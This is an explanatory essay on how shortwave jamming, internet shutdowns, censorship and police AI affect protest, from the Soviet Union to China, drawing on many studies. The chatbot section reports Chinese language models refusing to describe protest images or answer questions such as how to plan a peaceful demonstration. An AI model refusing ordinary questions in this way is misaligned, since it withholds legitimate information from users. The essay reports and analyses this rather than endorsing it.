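Shortwave signals bounce between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, so a transmitter in Western Europe can reach listeners thousands of kilometres away. Listeners' radios only receive, so they are much harder to find than a Starlink terminal. A broadcast can also tell everyone at once when and where to gather, although listeners can't reply and may not know who else is listening.

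The Soviet Union began jamming the Russian broadcasts of the Voice of America in 1948, and of the BBC soon afterwards. It relaxed this jamming when relations with the West improved and resumed it in crises, including the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and the Polish strikes of August 1980. It jammed Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that concentrated on Soviet affairs, without a break from the station's first days in March 1953 until November 1988.

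The Soviet Union jammed foreign shortwave broadcasts in two ways. Powerful distant transmitters bounced noise off the ionosphere to cover wide areas, but the ionosphere changes during the day, especially around dusk, and this often let the foreign signal through. Local transmitters in the cities were more reliable, but their noise faded within a few tens of kilometres, so people could often hear foreign stations better at a country cottage than in central Moscow. Soviet factories also left the higher shortwave bands out of radios for the home market, and hobbyists earned money by adding them back.

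By 1958 the Soviet Union had well over a thousand jamming transmitters. An internal Communist Party report that year is said to have found that jamming cost more than Soviet domestic and foreign broadcasting combined, yet left the foreign stations audible across most of the country. Western estimates of the later cost, which were only guesses, ran to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Radio Liberty's researchers estimated that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to a Western station in a typical week during the 1980s. They based this on interviews with more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990. The researchers worked for one of the broadcasters, and people allowed to travel weren't typical, though the researchers adjusted for the differences. After jamming ended, Radio Liberty's own weekly audience grew from about 10% of adults to about 15%. If the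 end of jamming caused all of this growth, jamming had kept away about a third of the station's potential listeners. But some of the growth probably came from the political excitement of those years and from people losing their fear of being caught.

Even with Soviet jamming, shortwave could therefore bring uncensored news to a far larger share of the population than Starlink could in Iran. Shortwave would reach a smaller share today, because most Soviet homes had a suitable radio and few young people now own one. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the BBC started new shortwave broadcasts to Ukraine and parts of Russia, but only for four hours a day. Governments can also jam such broadcasts most easily in big cities, where protesters usually gather.

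## Studies across many countries of shutdowns, mobile networks and protest

Governments in Egypt, Bangladesh and Iran cut communications while sending police or soldiers against protesters, so none of these cases shows what the shutdown did by itself. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of communications by comparing many places and periods.

### Counting shutdowns

Access Now's *Emboldened offenders, endangered communities* (2025), the #KeepItOn coalition's count for 2024, recorded at least 296 shutdowns in 54 countries. Rosson and Anthonio counted 313 in 52 countries for 2025. Part of the rise comes from the timing of the counts, because researchers had raised the 2024 total to 304 by the time the 2025 figure came out. The 2025 figure may also grow.

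Access Now tries to count decisions to disrupt communications, so it treats a series of cuts that follows from one decision as a single "instance". Iraq's six exam-related instances in 2025, for example, covered 52 separate disruptions. A disruption must last more than an hour to be counted. A block that continues into a new year is counted again, because Access Now treats it as a renewed decision. According to Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026), 54 shutdowns were still running when 2025 began, so about 259 of the 313 shutdowns counted for 2025 started that year.

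The count also depends on what people can document. India's total is high partly because courts there have required authorities to publish their shutdown orders. Myanmar's junta has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody recorded. Access Now had catalogued only 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities in 2025, three of them in Ukraine, but acknowledged reports of hundreds to thousands. The difficulty of documenting shutdowns largely explains why its count is so far below that of OSW, which counted 655 in Russia in one month.

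The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, keeps its own list of shutdowns. Its *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* lists 916 events over seven years, only slightly more than the 906 that Access Now counts for the last three of those years. The two organisations also differ on why governments shut networks down. For 2024, Access Now first reported 74 shutdowns linked to protests and political instability and 16 linked to exams, according to KICTANet's *Sharing Access Now’s 2024 #KeepItOn internet shutdown report*. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) gives 23 for protests and 85 for exams that year. The Internet Society probably counts separately many exam shutdowns that Access Now groups together, and Access Now's category of political instability is broad.

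Most shutdowns are short. The Internet Society found that 70.8% lasted a day or less, as did 83.1% of national ones, though shutdowns imposed during exams must account for many of these. The shutdowns in Egypt, which lasted five days, and Iran, which lasted 88, were therefore unusually long, and lessons from them may not apply to a shutdown of a few hours.

Neither list can show whether shutdowns work, because both leave out the tense moments when a government kept the network on.

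### Governments cut networks when they expect trouble

Suppose a protest draws 1,000 people in a calm week and 10,000 in a tense one, and a shutdown halves the turnout. A government that cuts the network only in tense weeks will face 5,000 protesters during shutdowns and 1,000 at other times. Someone who compared only these turnouts would conclude that shutdowns make protests five times larger, even though they halve them.

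The error can also go the other way, making shutdowns look more effective at suppressing protest than they are. Officials may cut the network when a protest is at its peak, and many protests shrink after their peak anyway. Or the army may arrive on the same night, as it did in Poland, and a study may attribute the soldiers' effect to the shutdown. Adjusting for the size of earlier protests helps only a little, since officials also act on police reports and rumours that researchers never see.

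A fair test of how losing communications affects protest needs an outage unrelated to politics. Accidental cable breaks might provide one. Exam shutdowns come fairly close, because officials set the dates without regard to unrest, but they usually last only hours, and many students are taking exams at the time.

The same difficulty affects a 2026 Internet Society comparison that examined whether governments copy their neighbours' shutdowns. It covered 2020 to 2025 and looked at countries with no earlier shutdown in its records. The chance of a first shutdown was 9.5% if a country across a land border had an active shutdown in the previous year, and about 1.0% if not. The Internet Society warns that this doesn't establish causation, because neighbouring countries often share wars and political crises. Some of the shutdowns counted as first ones also had predecessors, because the records start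 in 2019 and miss, for example, a 94-day shutdown in Cameroon in 2017.

### Lightning and phone masts in Africa

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) used lightning as a source of variation in mobile coverage that no government chose. Lightning damages phone equipment, so African areas with more lightning got coverage more slowly. They combined satellite data on lightning with detailed coverage maps and the locations of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012.

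They used lightning as an instrument, which is something that changes the supposed cause (here, phone coverage) without affecting the outcome in any other way. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of phones on protest = effect of lightning on protest ÷ effect of lightning on phone coverage

If heavy lightning lowers coverage by 10 percentage points and protests by 1%, going from no coverage to full coverage raises protests by about 10%. This calculation fails if lightning also affects protest in other ways, for example by damaging the power supply and slowing the local economy. To check for such effects, Manacorda and Tesei looked at periods before mobile phones were available and found no link between lightning and protest.

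*Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, found that mobile phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose 8% to 23% more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on how the researchers measured protest. The effect was stronger in cities, in countries that weren't democracies, and where the state had captured the traditional media.

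People with phones became more responsive both to bad economic news and to protest by those around them. Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half the effect to better information and half to better coordination. The coordination effect is expected under the threshold model. But the overall effect depends on a downturn, which suggests that phones help turn existing grievances into protests more than they create new ones.

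Most of the protest data came from news reports, and journalists may simply hear about more protests in places with phones. Surveys that asked Africans whether they had protested gave similar results, which makes this possible bias less worrying. The study mostly covers phones that could only call and text, before mobile internet and social media spread widely.

### A Russian social network and its founder's classmates

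Pavel Durov launched the social network VKontakte (VK) in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. The first users were mostly students there, who brought in friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there therefore had more VK users in 2011, when protests broke out over a fraudulent parliamentary election.

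*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) used these students as an instrument, as Manacorda and Tesei used lightning. It compared 625 cities, adjusting for the number of students each had sent to the university several years earlier or later. A 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points, and the number of protesters by 19%.

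VK seems to have helped people coordinate more than it turned them against the government. In cities with more VK users, the ruling party got more votes. The effect on protest grew with the size of the city and appeared only once VK use had passed a certain level. Among larger cities with the same total number of users, there was less protest where people were split between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, so the split should have mattered little if VK's main contribution was to spread news. If VK mainly helped people coordinate, a government could make organising harder by spreading people across several applications, even if all of them worked.

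Three years later the researchers discovered that they had the wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. In Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation*, they explain that correcting the coordinates made the instrument stop working. One extra unit of the student measure had originally predicted 0.132 more on the scale of VK users, and now it predicted only 0.029. Its link with protest was about 0.059. The simplified formula shows what this does to the result:

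original distances: 0.059 ÷ 0.132 ≈ 0.45

corrected distances: 0.059 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 2.0

The first figure means that a 10% increase in users raises the chance of a protest by about 4.5 percentage points, close to the published result. The second would mean about 20 points, but its margin of error is so wide that the estimate is almost useless, because dividing by a number close to zero greatly magnifies small errors.

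The researchers argue that the problem is technical. They had adjusted for each city's distance from both Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and with correct coordinates these two distances have a correlation of 0.98. The results return if they use only one of the distances, or if they use driving distances, which they prefer because students probably travelled by land. This explanation is reasonable, but a result that depends on how one measures the distance to Moscow deserves less confidence than the original article suggested. The direct link between Durov's classmates and protest remained after the correction.

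The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a simpler comparison in the corrigendum, which doesn't use the instrument, 10% more VK users is associated with only about a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of a protest and about 3.6% more protesters. This estimate could be too low, perhaps because the number of accounts is a poor measure of active use, or the estimate from the instrument could be too high.

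Neither the African nor the Russian estimate can be reversed to find the effect of a shutdown, because both compare places that had more or less access for years. When a government cuts off a city that has used VK since 2007, people there still know the people they met through it and what they think. But they may have become so used to organising online that they have no other way to do it, which would make the sudden loss worse than never having had VK.

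### Protest during shutdowns in Africa and India

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), by the digital rights researcher Jan Rydzak, compares daily protests in Indian states during 2016 with and without shutdowns. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak suggests that people replaced peaceful methods with violent ones that need less planning.

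Indian officials also cut the internet because they expect riots, which could by itself explain much of the pattern. Rydzak found that violence kept rising over successive days of a shutdown. This is harder to explain as a reaction to violence that had already happened, though officials may be good at spotting disputes that will last. The Internet Society notes that India's shutdowns often affect districts or smaller areas, so a comparison of whole states will include many protesters whose phones were working.

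In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) tracked protests day by day around shutdowns in several African countries and found no consistent fall. In some countries protests continued or grew. Hassanpour made a similar argument about Cairo. These studies are good evidence against the idea that a shutdown reliably stops protests, but they don't show that the same protests would have been smaller without a shutdown.

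In the threshold model, a shutdown can help some protests and hurt others, and such effects could cancel out in an average.

### Phone coverage and armed attacks

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into squares about 55 km across and compared phone coverage in 2007 with the location of organised violence in 2008. Violence was substantially more likely in squares with coverage. They argue that phones help armed groups cooperate and coordinate, much as they help protesters.

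In Iraq, by contrast, Shapiro and Weidmann found that insurgent violence fell as mobile phone coverage expanded. Their paper, *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), combined an operator's records of its masts from 2004 to 2009 with military reports of attacks. Violence fell both in whole districts and in the areas around particular masts.

Their explanation is that phones made it safer to inform on insurgents. An Iraqi who saw someone burying a bomb could call the authorities from home instead of walking to a checkpoint and risking being seen by neighbours. Phones also let American forces listen in and locate insurgents, and the records of masts and attacks can't fully separate the effect of this surveillance from the effect of civilians' tips.

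Part of the disagreement may come from the data, because Pierskalla and Hollenbach counted only violence that reached the news. Suppose two districts each have ten attacks, and reporters hear of nine in the district with phones and six in the one without. The district with phones then seems 50% more violent. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) compared news reports from Afghanistan with military records. Attacks in places with mobile coverage were more likely to reach the news, which accounted for some of the apparent effect of phones on violence. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied that their African result held up after they allowed for this bias.

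Both effects could also be real, if phones help whichever side is better placed to use them. In Iraq, the insurgents were already organised, and a large army was waiting to act on tips. In much of rural Africa, a new armed group gained a way to coordinate, while the nearest soldiers might be a day's drive away.

Insurgents have sometimes wanted networks turned off. The Taliban forced Afghan operators to switch off mobile masts at night, when foreign troops carried out many of their raids. Resistance forces in Myanmar have also restricted the internet for security reasons, according to the Myanmar Internet Project, which monitors shutdowns there.

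### Killings and internet access in Syria

The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied what the Syrian government did to its opponents when networks were off and when they were on. Officials choose when to shut networks down, which makes most estimates of a shutdown's effect unreliable. This problem matters much less here because Gohdes was asking when governments choose to cut communications.

In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Gohdes compared nationwide internet blackouts in the first years of Syria's civil war with daily records of government killings. The government killed more people during blackouts, especially in areas where its forces were fighting armed rebels. She concluded that the army used blackouts as part of larger offensives, to keep the rebels from coordinating.

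Another possibility is that the government wanted to hide the killing. To test this, Gohdes estimated the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlap between lists of the dead kept by different Syrian groups. In the simplest version of the method, suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 people are on both. The first list includes 300 of the second list's 500 names, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all deaths, the total is 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000. The two lists together have 800 different names, so 200 deaths are missing from both.

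This works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. That is rarely quite true, so Gohdes used more than two lists and models that allow for some dependence between them. She found no sign that a larger share of deaths went unrecorded during blackouts.

Rosson and Anthonio count 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses, and often describe concealment as the aim. Gohdes's result is evidence against permanent concealment as the aim in Syria, but not against delay, because her lists record deaths that people eventually documented. A government may be satisfied if the videos come out a week late. In Tanzania in October 2025, people filmed police shooting protesters during a five-day blackout. According to the activist Maria Sarungi, they could send out only small batches of footage at the time, and the rest became important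 evidence after the internet returned.

Gohdes's *Repression Technology* (2020) looked at differences within Syria, using descriptions of more than 60,000 killings by the government between 2013 and 2015. The government had singled out some victims, such as people whom security forces arrested and then executed. Others died in shelling or bombing that could have hit anyone nearby. Gohdes sorted a sample of the descriptions by hand and trained a machine-learning program on it to sort the rest.

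She then compared the killings with how well the internet worked in each province. Where people had better access, a larger share of the killings was targeted rather than indiscriminate. Gohdes argues that a working network gives the government information about particular opponents, and that without this information it is more likely to attack whole areas.

Control of territory could also explain the pattern. The phone network works in a city the government holds, and the police can arrest people at home, whereas bombing has wrecked the masts in a rebel-held city and the government can do little except shell it. Gohdes accounted for which side controlled each area, but control of a Syrian province was often partial and could change within weeks. The evidence for the pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence that internet access caused the government to choose its victims more precisely.

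### What a ruler loses by cutting the network

Gohdes's two studies suggest that a ruler who cuts the network makes it harder for opponents to act together, but also loses much of the information they reveal by using it. In February 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Syria's government unblocked Facebook and YouTube. Some activists suspected that it wanted to watch them, and security officers later forced detainees to hand over their passwords.

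Whether a government gains more from a shutdown than from surveillance depends partly on how long the shutdown lasts. If the police identify ten of an underground movement's 200 organisers each week from calls and messages, a three-day shutdown during an army assault would prevent them from identifying about four. That is a small loss if the shutdown keeps the defenders from calling for help. Over ten weeks, the police would miss 100 organisers, or half the movement. A government therefore has reason to shut the network down for short operations and use it for surveillance in between. If opponents encrypt their messages or keep off their phones, the police learn less from a working network, so the government loses less by shutting it down.

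Governments can also avoid part of the trade-off. If officials cut the internet but leave phone calls on, operators still know who called whom and where the phones were. Iran's domestic network and Russia's Max go further by letting people keep sending messages that the authorities may be able to read.

Rosson and Anthonio list only two shutdowns in China in 2025, compared with 65 in India. Access Now says pervasive censorship and surveillance leave the Chinese authorities with much less need to cut people off, although the danger of reporting shutdowns from China also keeps the number down. The Internet Society also ranks countries by days under restriction, and it puts China first because China has blocked Google, Facebook and other foreign services continuously since before the records began.

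## China: selective censorship, police surveillance and what AI adds

China's government can usually avoid internet shutdowns by removing the posts it fears and leaving everything else online. Because people can still shop, chat and complain, most have little reason to learn to use a VPN. Many did learn when the government suddenly blocked Instagram. Censorship used to depend mainly on people reading posts, but AI now does much of that work, and police forces have bought AI that recognises faces and searches records. It is much harder to establish whether AI has reduced protest, and the best evidence concerns only facial recognition.

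### Which posts the censors removed

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors removed most of their targets within 24 hours, so the researchers had to collect posts quickly. They analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts from about 3.7 million, covering 85 topics that ranged from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a video game.

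Censors removed about 13% of all posts. A topic's political sensitivity made little difference. They removed 24% of posts on topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive, 17% on moderately sensitive topics and 16% on topics of low sensitivity.

Whether an event might bring people together mattered more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posts and identified the event behind each one. For each burst, they took the share of posts that censors removed and subtracted the share removed on the same topic at other times. If censors usually removed 4% of posts on a topic but 31% during a burst, the difference would be 27 percentage points.

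The average was 27 points for events with "collective action potential", −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. An event had this potential if it involved a protest or crowd, concerned someone who had organised one before, or stirred the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, because censors removed a lot of both whether or not a crowd was likely.

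Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of Ai Weiwei's arrest on 3 April 2011, when both posts about him and removals of those posts surged. Other cases had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed much of the discussion. Censors also removed every post on a local Wenzhou website that supported Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's backing and had once built an organisation with more than 400 members.

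During these events, censors removed posts that praised the government as well as posts that attacked it. King and colleagues think censors judged only whether a post was about the event, which is much easier than judging whether it might start a protest. Even so, people had to do most of the sorting. After riots in the town of Zengcheng, for example, they would have had to separate posts about the riots from posts about the local lychee harvest.

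The study missed posts that keyword filters blocked before publication and posts that people were too afraid to write. It also left out short-message services such as Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter.

### An experiment and some challenges

In a 2014 experiment published in *Science*, the same three researchers tested whether censors removed posts about protests because of their topic or for some other reason, such as coarse language. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own, some for the government and some against it, about events that did or didn't involve collective action. Censors removed posts about collective action much more often, and whether a post supported the government made no clear difference.

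The team also set up its own social media site in China and bought standard censorship software for it. The supplier's support staff recommended two or three human censors for every 50,000 users. At that rate, a service with 500 million users would need 20,000 to 30,000 censors.

Other researchers have disputed how much criticism the government tolerates. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action explanation with Tai's argument that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the criticism left uncensored in the 2011 data came from consultations in which officials asked for public comments. The survival of criticism that the government requested is weak evidence that it tolerates other criticism.

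The economists Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu challenged the other half of the finding when they found millions of posts about protests on Weibo between 2009 and 2013. In a later study, they found that Weibo helped protests and strikes spread from city to city, even though it carried hardly any posts that explicitly helped people organise. This is what one would expect from the threshold model.

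The 2011 data also come from before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, and censors seem to have become less tolerant of criticism since. HRIC (2026), a monthly bulletin from the group Human Rights in China, reports that censors deleted WeChat posts asking why a dam in Guangxi had failed a year after a costly safety upgrade. They also deleted references to a light aircraft hitting Beijing's tallest skyscraper, though the crash was unlikely to start a protest. The bulletin selects striking removals, so it can't replace a random sample. The finding that censors focus on collective action still has good support, but they may not leave most criticism alone today.

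### When biased information protects a government

Deleting posts about protests hides how many people are taking part. A government can also try to look stronger than it is. The economist Chris Edmond published a model of this in 2013.

In the model, a government has a strength θ that citizens can't observe directly. It falls if the share of citizens who protest is larger than θ. Protesting costs each person p, and a protester gains 1 if the government falls. Each citizen receives a private signal

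x = θ + a + noise

where a is the amount by which the government exaggerates its strength, at some cost to itself.

If there is no exaggeration, the government falls whenever θ is below 1 − p. If p is 0.4, it survives only if overthrowing it would take more than 60% of citizens.

Citizens in the model know that the government may exaggerate its strength, but they can't correct for this because governments exaggerate by different amounts. A government that is going to fall anyway has no reason to produce propaganda, and a very strong one hardly needs it. Governments that are only just strong enough to survive exaggerate the most. A citizen who sees signs of strength therefore can't tell whether the government is strong or barely able to survive.

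Edmond found that biasing the information people receive makes a government harder to overthrow if each signal is precise enough, because people then rely heavily on what they see and the same bias moves all of them in the same direction. Adding more sources of information makes the government easier to overthrow if it has to spend resources to bias each one, unless it has strong economies of scale in controlling information.

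AI might affect the condition about economies of scale. Suppose a government can spend 100 units on manipulation, and biasing one source by hand costs 1 unit. It can bias every source if there are 100, but only 1% of them if there are 10,000. If it instead pays 50 units for software that costs 0.005 units per source to run, it can bias all 10,000 for the same 100 units.

King and colleagues cite Edmond's point that information becomes harder to control as the number of sources grows, and argue that China overcame this problem nationwide. In 2011 it relied largely on human labour to do so. Edmond's model leaves out anger at censorship, and it deals with people's beliefs about how strong a government is rather than whether they like it.

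### Ten months offline in Xinjiang

When selective censorship seemed insufficient, the government shut down communications more broadly. On 5 July 2009, a protest by Uyghurs in Ürümqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, turned into ethnic violence that killed 197 people by the official count. The authorities cut the internet across Xinjiang, which had more than 20 million people, and blocked text messages and international calls.

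People could still reach some local websites. In late December the authorities unblocked a few state news sites, and in January they restored text messaging with a daily limit. Full service, with the usual national censorship, returned in May 2010, about ten months after the shutdown began. Allowing only selected sites was an early, crude version of the allowlists that Iran and Russia adopted later.

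The shutdown didn't prevent every large protest. In early September 2009, tens of thousands of Han Chinese residents marched in Ürümqi over rumours and reports of syringe attacks, and demanded that the region's party leader resign. They lived in the same city and could spread the alarm by word of mouth and ordinary phone calls. The authorities used force against both Han and Uyghur protesters, but far more severely against Uyghurs, so the shutdown alone can't explain why Uyghurs didn't protest again on that scale.

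In the following years the authorities built a dense surveillance system in Xinjiang. The system needs working phones and networks, which fits the trade-off Gohdes described in Syria, where a government that cuts communications also loses information.

### Facial recognition and later unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best estimate of how police AI affects unrest. It combines 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. Police and other public security bodies signed 28,023 of these contracts with makers of facial-recognition AI.

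The researchers first found that police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something typically varies, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to it.

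Because police buy more AI in restless places, a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, much as Manacorda and Tesei had used lightning. They started with 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, and let a statistical procedure pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether favourable weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. Leaving out the other terms, their main estimate is

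unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × police AI

with everything measured in standard deviations from the average. Where police have an average amount of AI, weather that is one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92. Where they have one standard deviation more AI than average, the same weather raises it by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or a quarter less. If the weather would have added four incidents in the first place, it would add three in the second.

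The effect was at least twice as large where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest. AI that the same local governments had bought for purposes other than public security didn't reduce it either, so the result is less likely to merely reflect some places being richer or better run.

The margin of error is wide, ranging from practically no reduction to a reduction of about half. "Unrest" here also covers more than protests, which made up only about a quarter of the incidents. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The results were similar for each kind of incident.

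Relying on news reports is another possible weakness. If the police forces that bought the most AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall more than it did. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. That seems to conflict with King and colleagues' finding that censors removed posts about protests, although Qin and colleagues found many such posts on Weibo.

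The study also found that police departments were hiring fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs. This is some of the only statistical evidence that AI lets a government control people with fewer staff, though it concerns police patrols and paperwork rather than soldiers willing to shoot.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, before police had language models, and they excluded national events, so we can't use their estimate to predict how the technology would perform against a protest in many cities at once.

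### What police buyers ask for

More recent evidence comes mostly from tenders, company brochures and police announcements. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) collected many of these in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank.

Shanghai's Pudong district has a "City Brain" that combines data from cameras, emergency calls and other sources. By 2021 it reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang, also in Pudong, sought an AI system to analyse its own video, and Baidu, one of China's biggest technology companies, got the work. The tender was for software that could "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", but it didn't specify how large a crowd had to be.

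Software that notices a crowd forming could let police disperse the first arrivals before others see enough people to join. But a tender records only what the buyer wanted. Officers would soon ignore an alarm that went off for every queue outside a shop, and Pudong has published no figures for false alarms or for protests the software prevented.

In 2025 many police departments announced that they had added DeepSeek, a language model developed in China, to their systems. The police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said DeepSeek could help analyse suspects' movements and decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues treat some of these claims as evidence of what officials want rather than of what the systems can do. They warn that officials and suppliers both have a motive to exaggerate, because Beijing rewards the use of AI.

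An inaccurate system can also do harm. In Xinjiang, police used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which Uyghurs to investigate or detain. It wrongly marked some people as high-risk, but police had orders to follow it without question. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared this platform with five systems in other countries, including the United States and Britain. They list users' failure to follow rules meant to keep humans in control as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices. A ruler who wants to frighten a whole population may accept a high rate of false accusations.

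### What software censors and what people still read

The censors King and colleagues studied in 2011 had only limited help from software, and no program at the time could come close to their accuracy. AI now does much of China's online censorship, according to Ryan and colleagues. It scans text, pictures, sound and video, and can delete banned material within seconds. It also pushes sensitive posts down the rankings, and the people who wrote them may not realise that few others can see them.

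China's law makes each platform responsible for what its users post, so smaller companies buy censorship systems from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Tencent's product can check group chats and announcements on workplace platforms, and assigns users risk scores based on their behaviour. Officials still decide much of what is forbidden. Between 2017 and 2020, they sent at least 718 censorship directives to one video company, LeTV, according to documents described by Human Rights in China (HRIC).

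ASPI's researchers also examined more than 100 job advertisements for censors. Employers wanted people with "political acumen" who could sense which stories were about to become sensitive. Software passes doubtful posts to these workers, who deal with satire, coded language and sudden changes in the party line. They also handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which commercial models still process poorly. The government is paying for models that can monitor those languages.

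The remaining human work could matter in a crisis, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users write 100 million posts a day, software handles 99% of them without human review, and one person can check 1,000 a day. The platform needs 1,000 censors, compared with 100,000 if people checked every post. If protesters adopt new slang overnight and the software has to leave 5% of posts to people, the platform needs 5,000. Better models would reduce that shortage, perhaps greatly.

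A leaked dataset partly shows how someone tried to build such a model. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found about 133,000 examples of Chinese text in an unprotected database on a Baidu server. Instructions in the files told a language model to look for sensitive material on politics, social life and the military. Topics that could cause unrest, such as pollution, fraud and labour disputes, had the highest priority. One of the texts was a business owner's complaint about police officers who extorted money.

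The examples suggest that a language model could recognise a grievance expressed without banned words. However, nobody has established who built the dataset, whether the resulting system ever ran on a platform, or how many posts it misclassified.

### Chatbots and pictures of protest

People increasingly ask chatbots questions instead of searching for posts, so a government also has reason to control the answers. China's technical standard requires a language model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions about forbidden subjects. A related set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

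ASPI tested whether the restrictions extended to pictures. It used about 200 images, of which 160 covered 12 sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and the rest formed three small comparison groups. It asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe the pictures and explain their significance in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

How often a model answered depended heavily on which company ran it. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered fewer than 30% of the questions about sensitive images when run on Alibaba's own international service. When an American provider ran it, Qwen answered 98% in English, but only 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Alibaba's service therefore seems to add a filter, while some of the restrictions are part of the model.

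One comparison group consisted of pictures unrelated to China, mainly of protests such as Black Lives Matter marches and a farmers' protest in India. Qwen answered 85% of the questions about these pictures through Alibaba and all of them through the American provider. The filter seems to treat protest in general as sensitive, much as human censors did in 2011.

This test measures what chatbots tell their users. It doesn't measure how well AI finds posts on a platform, let alone whether chatbots' refusals to answer keep people from protesting. ChatGPT also showed some signs of caution, so not every guarded answer is Chinese political censorship.

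### Geedge Networks and its customers

The Great Firewall, which filters traffic between China and the rest of the world, has also become a product for export. In September 2025, researchers and journalists began publishing findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents, most of them from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with close links to Fang Binxing, known as the architect of the firewall. Students threw shoes and eggs at Fang in 2011, and the incident was among the most heavily censored events that King and colleagues studied.

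Geedge's main product is a gateway that an operator installs in its data centres. It performs deep packet inspection, blocks sites and VPNs, and can link traffic to individual subscribers. The documents identify Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers. In Myanmar, 13 operators had the equipment in 26 data centres, and a dashboard showed it monitoring 81 million connections at once. Geedge also worked on provincial firewalls inside China, including one in Xinjiang.

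The leak is stronger evidence than a brochure because it includes internal support tickets and records of equipment at customers' sites. Some features were still experimental, including a score for each internet user that would fall if the user didn't provide identifying information. Much of the system relies on ordinary rules and known traffic patterns rather than advanced AI. A government without China's engineers could still use it to set up internet filtering within a few years. Crisis Group expected Myanmar's junta to have trouble recruiting people to solve the problems involved, but the supplier's staff could solve them instead.

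An HRIC bulletin reports that, by July 2026, other leaked documents indicated that China's own firewall had become much better at recognising particular VPNs, which could help censors decide which services to block next. The bulletin also describes a method, developed at a Chinese police university, for identifying the apps in use on a phone from its faint electromagnetic signals, even in airplane mode. The method might threaten users of mesh messaging, but no police force is known to have used it on a crowd.

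### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that barriers put up under the government's strict Covid-19 rules had stopped residents from escaping, which officials denied. Crowds protested in Ürümqi the next day, and over the weekend people gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities. Some held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign.

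This was China's most widespread political protest in decades, and it began in Ürümqi, one of the most heavily watched cities in the world. Most of the protesters there seem to have been Han Chinese. Uyghurs, the main targets of the city's surveillance, faced far worse punishment and largely stayed away. Surveillance may therefore have deterred the people it threatened most without preventing the protest.

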